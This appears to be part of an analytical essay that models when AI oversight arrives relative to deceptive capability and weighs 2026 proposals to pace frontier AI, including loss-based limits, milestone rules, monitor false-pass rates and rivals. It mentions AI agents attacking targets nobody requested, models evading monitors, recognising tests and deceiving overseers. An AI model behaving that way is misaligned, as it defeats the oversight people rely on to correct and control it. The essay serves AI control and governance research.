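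The next table keeps both timelines fixed and varies how the two dates depend on each other.

| Relationship between the two times | Oversight first with no delay | With a one-year delay | With a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight always takes twice as long | 0 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Clayton copula, tau 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Independent | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Tsiatis's negatively dependent example | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

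Delaying capability by one year raises the probability that oversight arrives first by 4 to 18 percentage points. The gain is largest where oversight looks least likely to arrive first, because in those cases it tends to arrive soon after capability. With a five-year delay, the dependence between the two arrival times hardly matters.

A pause helps only if it begins before deceptive capability arrives. If the company schedules its one-year pause for three years from now, the probability under independence that oversight arrives first rises only to 0.36, because there is a 59% chance that either oversight or deceptive capability will have arrived before the pause starts.

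### Why conditional forecasts mislead

A forecasting site might ask how likely oversight is to come first if a company pauses, and if it doesn't. The difference between the answers doesn't measure the effect of a pause, because companies tend to pause when they are alarmed.

Suppose a situation is equally likely to be dangerous or calm. The hazard of deceptive capability is 0.4 in dangerous situations and 0.1 in calm ones, and the hazard of oversight is 0.1 in both. The company pauses for a year in 90% of dangerous situations and 10% of calm ones.

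| | Oversight first without a pause | Oversight first with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situation | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Calm situation | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| All cases the forecaster expects to see | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The pause helps in both situations, yet an accurate forecaster would give 0.30 for futures with a pause and 0.47 for futures without one, so a manager who took the difference as the effect of pausing would never pause.

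Question writers can avoid this by asking about a pause whose timing is unrelated to the danger, such as a legally required pause that starts on a date drawn by lottery. They can also ask for both forecasts after the company has published what it knows, so both refer to the same situation.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies to improve AI models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. He did so because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

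Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies first give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. In the running example, a one-year delay raises the probability that oversight comes first from 0.33 to 0.40, and a two-year delay raises it to 0.45. These gains are modest. A reduction as large as Amodei expects would require alignment research to be close to success or to go much faster during the slowdown.

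Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of rule in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that companies should compare models by pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Developers would agree on a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then set further limits, each with its own milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the main paragraph of the proposal.

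overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists his figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He also expects today's alignment audits to get less reliable there, and models to recognise tests more often. At the rate at which OpenAI's published losses have fallen since February 2026, a model at 0.76 is less than five months from 0.70. At the rate before that, it would be nearly three years away. The time left to agree on a limit is therefore very uncertain.

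The same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. Another of Amodei's proposals would bar a company from using a new frontier-advancing model for AI research for a set number of days after training it. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

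That proposal fixes the length of the delay, but oversight may still not arrive in time. Under Pachocki's rule, the company must wait for the milestone, however long that takes.

### Pretraining loss as the limit

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A limit on loss also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because it responds to better methods as well as to bigger computers. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a compute limit at that level would have missed them.

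His main objection is that loss misses reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the comparison, which uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

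A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differ in capability despite nearly identical losses, scoring 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a minimum capability, but a high loss doesn't guarantee that a model is weak. A limit requires that a high loss guarantee weakness, because the company will treat every model within the limit as safe to build.

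The gap can last for years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If OpenAI had set a pretraining limit in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's successors, nearly all of its progress up to late 2025 would have stayed below that limit.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports two further objections from Kaplan. A company could easily change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

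Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and loss is usually averaged per token. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a text equally well but one splits it into 30% more tokens, its loss will be 0.54 when the other's is 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this, provided that both companies use the same test text. OpenAI staff said that such adjustments would be easy and that the post was not a detailed proposal.

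Kaplan wants companies to track three things alongside loss: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Of these, the ability to evade monitors is closest to deceptive capability. Adding a capability score would have caught o3, though Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### What a milestone rule guarantees

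Let L be the date on which the company would reach the limit without the rule, and M the date on which it meets the milestone. If the company obeys, it crosses the limit on

max(L, M),

the later of the two dates. The milestone can't come second, whatever the hazards and however the dates depend on each other. Forecasters no longer need to estimate the order of these two dates.

The rule, though, orders only the measurements of oversight and deceptive capability. Oversight itself comes first only if meeting the milestone means that oversight is adequate and no model within the limit can already deceive its overseers. If each condition has an independent 10% chance of failing, the rule works 81% of the time.

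#### How long the company waits

Suppose both measurements are perfect, so that L is the capability time Y and M is the oversight time X. The company waits X − Y years if deceptive capability would have come first, and not at all otherwise. In both cases, the wait equals X minus the date of the first arrival, so

mean wait = mean of X − mean time to the first arrival.

In the running example, the mean of X is ten years. Under independence, the first arrival takes 10/3 years on average, so the mean wait is 10 − 10/3, or about 6.7 years. Dependence changes only the 10/3 term in this subtraction.

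| Relationship between the two times | Chance that the company has to wait | Mean time to first arrival, in years | Mean wait, in years | Chance of waiting more than ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight always takes twice as long | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.14 |
| Clayton copula, tau 0.5 | 0.80 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 0.18 |
| Independent | 0.67 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0.25 |
| Tsiatis's negatively dependent example | 0.63 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 0.28 |
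| The earlier one event, the later the other | 0.62 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 0.31 |

The means include futures with no wait. Positive dependence makes a wait more likely, but it shortens the average wait because oversight usually arrives soon after capability.

The first and last rows are the extremes for these two timelines. The mean time to the first arrival is the area under the curve S(t), the probability that neither event has happened by time t. S(t) can't be higher than e^(−0.2t), the probability that deceptive capability hasn't arrived, or lower than e^(−0.1t) + e^(−0.2t) − 1. The areas under those two limits (with zero in place of any negative value) are 5.0 and 2.1 years. Subtracting them from oversight's mean arrival time of 10 years gives a mean wait between 5.0 and 7.9 years under any dependence. The same timelines allow the probability that oversight arrives first to be anything from 0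 to 0.75. A company with two good timelines can therefore forecast its mean wait much better than it can forecast which event would have arrived first.

Records of first arrivals alone give the mean time to the first arrival but not the mean of X, so the wait could last a few days or forever.

#### False passes

While the company waits for adequate oversight, it faces a new competing risk, that inadequate tools might pass its test first. Suppose the company tests its tools every quarter, and inadequate tools have a small chance of passing each time.

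| Chance that inadequate tools pass a quarterly test | Chance that a false pass ends the wait |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 16% |
| 2% | 44% |

A 2% error rate matters because the company may run dozens of tests before adequate tools exist. At that rate, oversight actually comes first in 71% of all futures with the rule, compared with 33% without it. In futures with a wait, false passes also cut its mean length from ten years to less than six. An unexpectedly short wait may therefore mean that the test is too easy.

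Requiring two passes in a row helps if the errors are independent, but much less if a model that fools the tools in March can fool them the same way in June.

The company also can't test its tools on models beyond the limit, where they have to work, because it hasn't built those models yet. If the odds of a catch halve with each generation, as in the earlier monitoring example, monitors that catch 95% of planted deceptions today will catch only about 90% with the first model past the limit. To catch 95% with that model, they need to catch about 97.4% now.

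### Rivals who keep going

A company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports Anthropic's view that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show they had slowed. Anthropic's record gives some reason for doubt, since Quartz (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the company had walked back an internal pledge to halt development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any self-policing by the industry and points out that Anthropic is leading the commercial race while preparing to go public.

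In the running example, suppose the leading company stops at the limit, and a rival that ignores the rule then reaches deceptive capability at a constant hazard of 0.05 a year. Oversight arrives before the leader reaches the limit one time in three. In the other two-thirds of cases, it arrives before the rival reaches deceptive capability with probability 0.1 / 0.15. The total probability that oversight comes first is therefore 0.78. If the rival is as fast as the leader was, with a hazard of 0.2, the total falls to 0.56. This is still higher than the 0.33 when the leader doesn't stop, because the rival's hazard begins only after the leader reaches the limit.

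Worries about rivals usually concern China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage over China is having nine times as much computing power for AI, which matters more than its lead of a few months in research. He estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, enough to do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On those figures, the US lab could match the Chinese one with under a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack adds that by rushing, OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

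The argument is weaker if export controls fail or China steals the models, and Parrack treats better security as part of the case for pacing. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic pacing would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to work from. If so, the rival's hazard is also partly under American control. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, supports restraint in principle but worries about ceding ground to authoritarian states, which he treats as a danger in its own right. A first-arrival probability doesn't include that danger, so a government could accept the 0.78 and still reject the policy.

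### Progress out of sight

A company can stay within a limit on its models while its researchers keep finding better ways to train them. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that these improvements would accumulate, and that pacing would probably end suddenly if China stole them. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods each year double what a given amount of computing power can achieve. After a wait of 6.7 years, the company's old computers could do what would once have taken about 100 times as many. Its first model past the limit might then be far more capable than anything the milestone was meant to cover.

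Stein-Perlman prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how that could work. Each company logs every job on its chips and publishes the share that goes to capabilities research. In their example, pacing cuts that share from 66% to 20%, with 51% going to serving customers. They think a simple version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to evade them. A cap slows the discovery of new methods because experiments need chips, but it can't stop researchers from having good ideas. Carlsmith also expects algorithmic progress to make any computing power that escapes the controls increasingly capable.

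Outside evaluators working inside the companies could also look for hidden progress, although redactions like those in METR's assessment of Anthropic limit what they can tell the public. They can still confirm whether a company obeyed a rule without publishing the details, if the rule is precise enough for a yes-or-no answer.

Successive capability limits make each jump smaller but create more opportunities for a false pass. If each of five milestones has a 10% chance of passing inadequate tools, and the errors are independent, the chance of no false passes is only 59%.

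### Safety research that needs stronger models

If researchers can learn to oversee strong models only by studying them, delaying capability also delays oversight. Amodei made this argument about an earlier proposal to pause in 2023, which he thinks would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models, by contrast, offer an almost endless supply of useful lessons.

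His reply may be right for now and wrong later, because researchers could run out of things to learn from models at the limit. The hazard of oversight during the wait determines how much this matters:

| Effect of stopping at the limit | Hazard of oversight during the wait | Mean wait, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Spare computing power doubles the pace of safety research | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| No effect | 0.1 | 6.7 |
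| Lack of stronger models halves the pace | 0.05 | 13.3 |
| Safety research can't advance without stronger models | 0 | The wait never ends in two-thirds of futures |

This range is wider than the range that dependence produces, so a company should put more effort into finding out which row describes it. It could check how much of its recent safety work it could have done on models a year older.

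How regulators draw the line between safety and capabilities also affects the hazard. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition that leaves companies free to use their remaining computing power for safety. It errs toward classing harmless work as capabilities research, which makes the rule harder to evade but may put some safety work under the cap.

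### What a lab should publish

A company that adopts a milestone rule could publish a statement like this one. All its numbers are illustrative, and the forecasts come from the running example.

> We will not train a model past the limit until we meet the milestone. The limit is a loss of 0.70 per token on the shared test text, adjusted for each company's tokenizer, or an agreed score on a capability test taken after all training, whichever a model would reach first. We meet the milestone when an outside institute finds, in two consecutive quarterly tests, that our monitors catch at least 97.4% of planted deceptions by our strongest model and wrongly flag no more than 1% of its honest work. We estimate a 0.5% chance that inadequate monitors would achieve this in any given quarter. Assuming that stopping does not affect safety research, our mean wait is 5.0 years if oversight always takes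 twice as long as deceptive capability, 5.4 years under a Clayton copula with a tau of 0.5, and 6.7 years if the two are independent. The chance that we wait more than ten years is between 14% and 25%. Even below the limit, we will stop training if an agent evades its monitors outside a test, if the monitors' catch rate falls below 90%, if an audit shows that an existing model could deceive us, or if the institute loses access to our models. The institute decides whether any of these has happened.

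The false-pass rate is the hardest to estimate. Researchers have to build monitors they know are inadequate, for example by training models to beat them, and then see how many pass. If none passes in 600 independent trials, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%. Trials that reuse the same few models are not independent, so 600 of them provide weaker evidence.

The stop triggers need to be as precise as the milestone. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that it could build AI safely. Outsiders can't check that belief, but they can check whether a catch rate fell below 90%. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer followed incidents, whereas a falling catch rate could prompt a stop before the first serious incident.

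Forecasts of the wait also help outsiders judge whether a company is likely to keep its promise. If a company forecasts a 6.7-year wait but has told investors to expect a much stronger model next year, it either doesn't believe its forecast or plans to abandon the rule. A company that revises the milestone should publish both the old and new forecasts, so readers can see how much the change shortens the wait.
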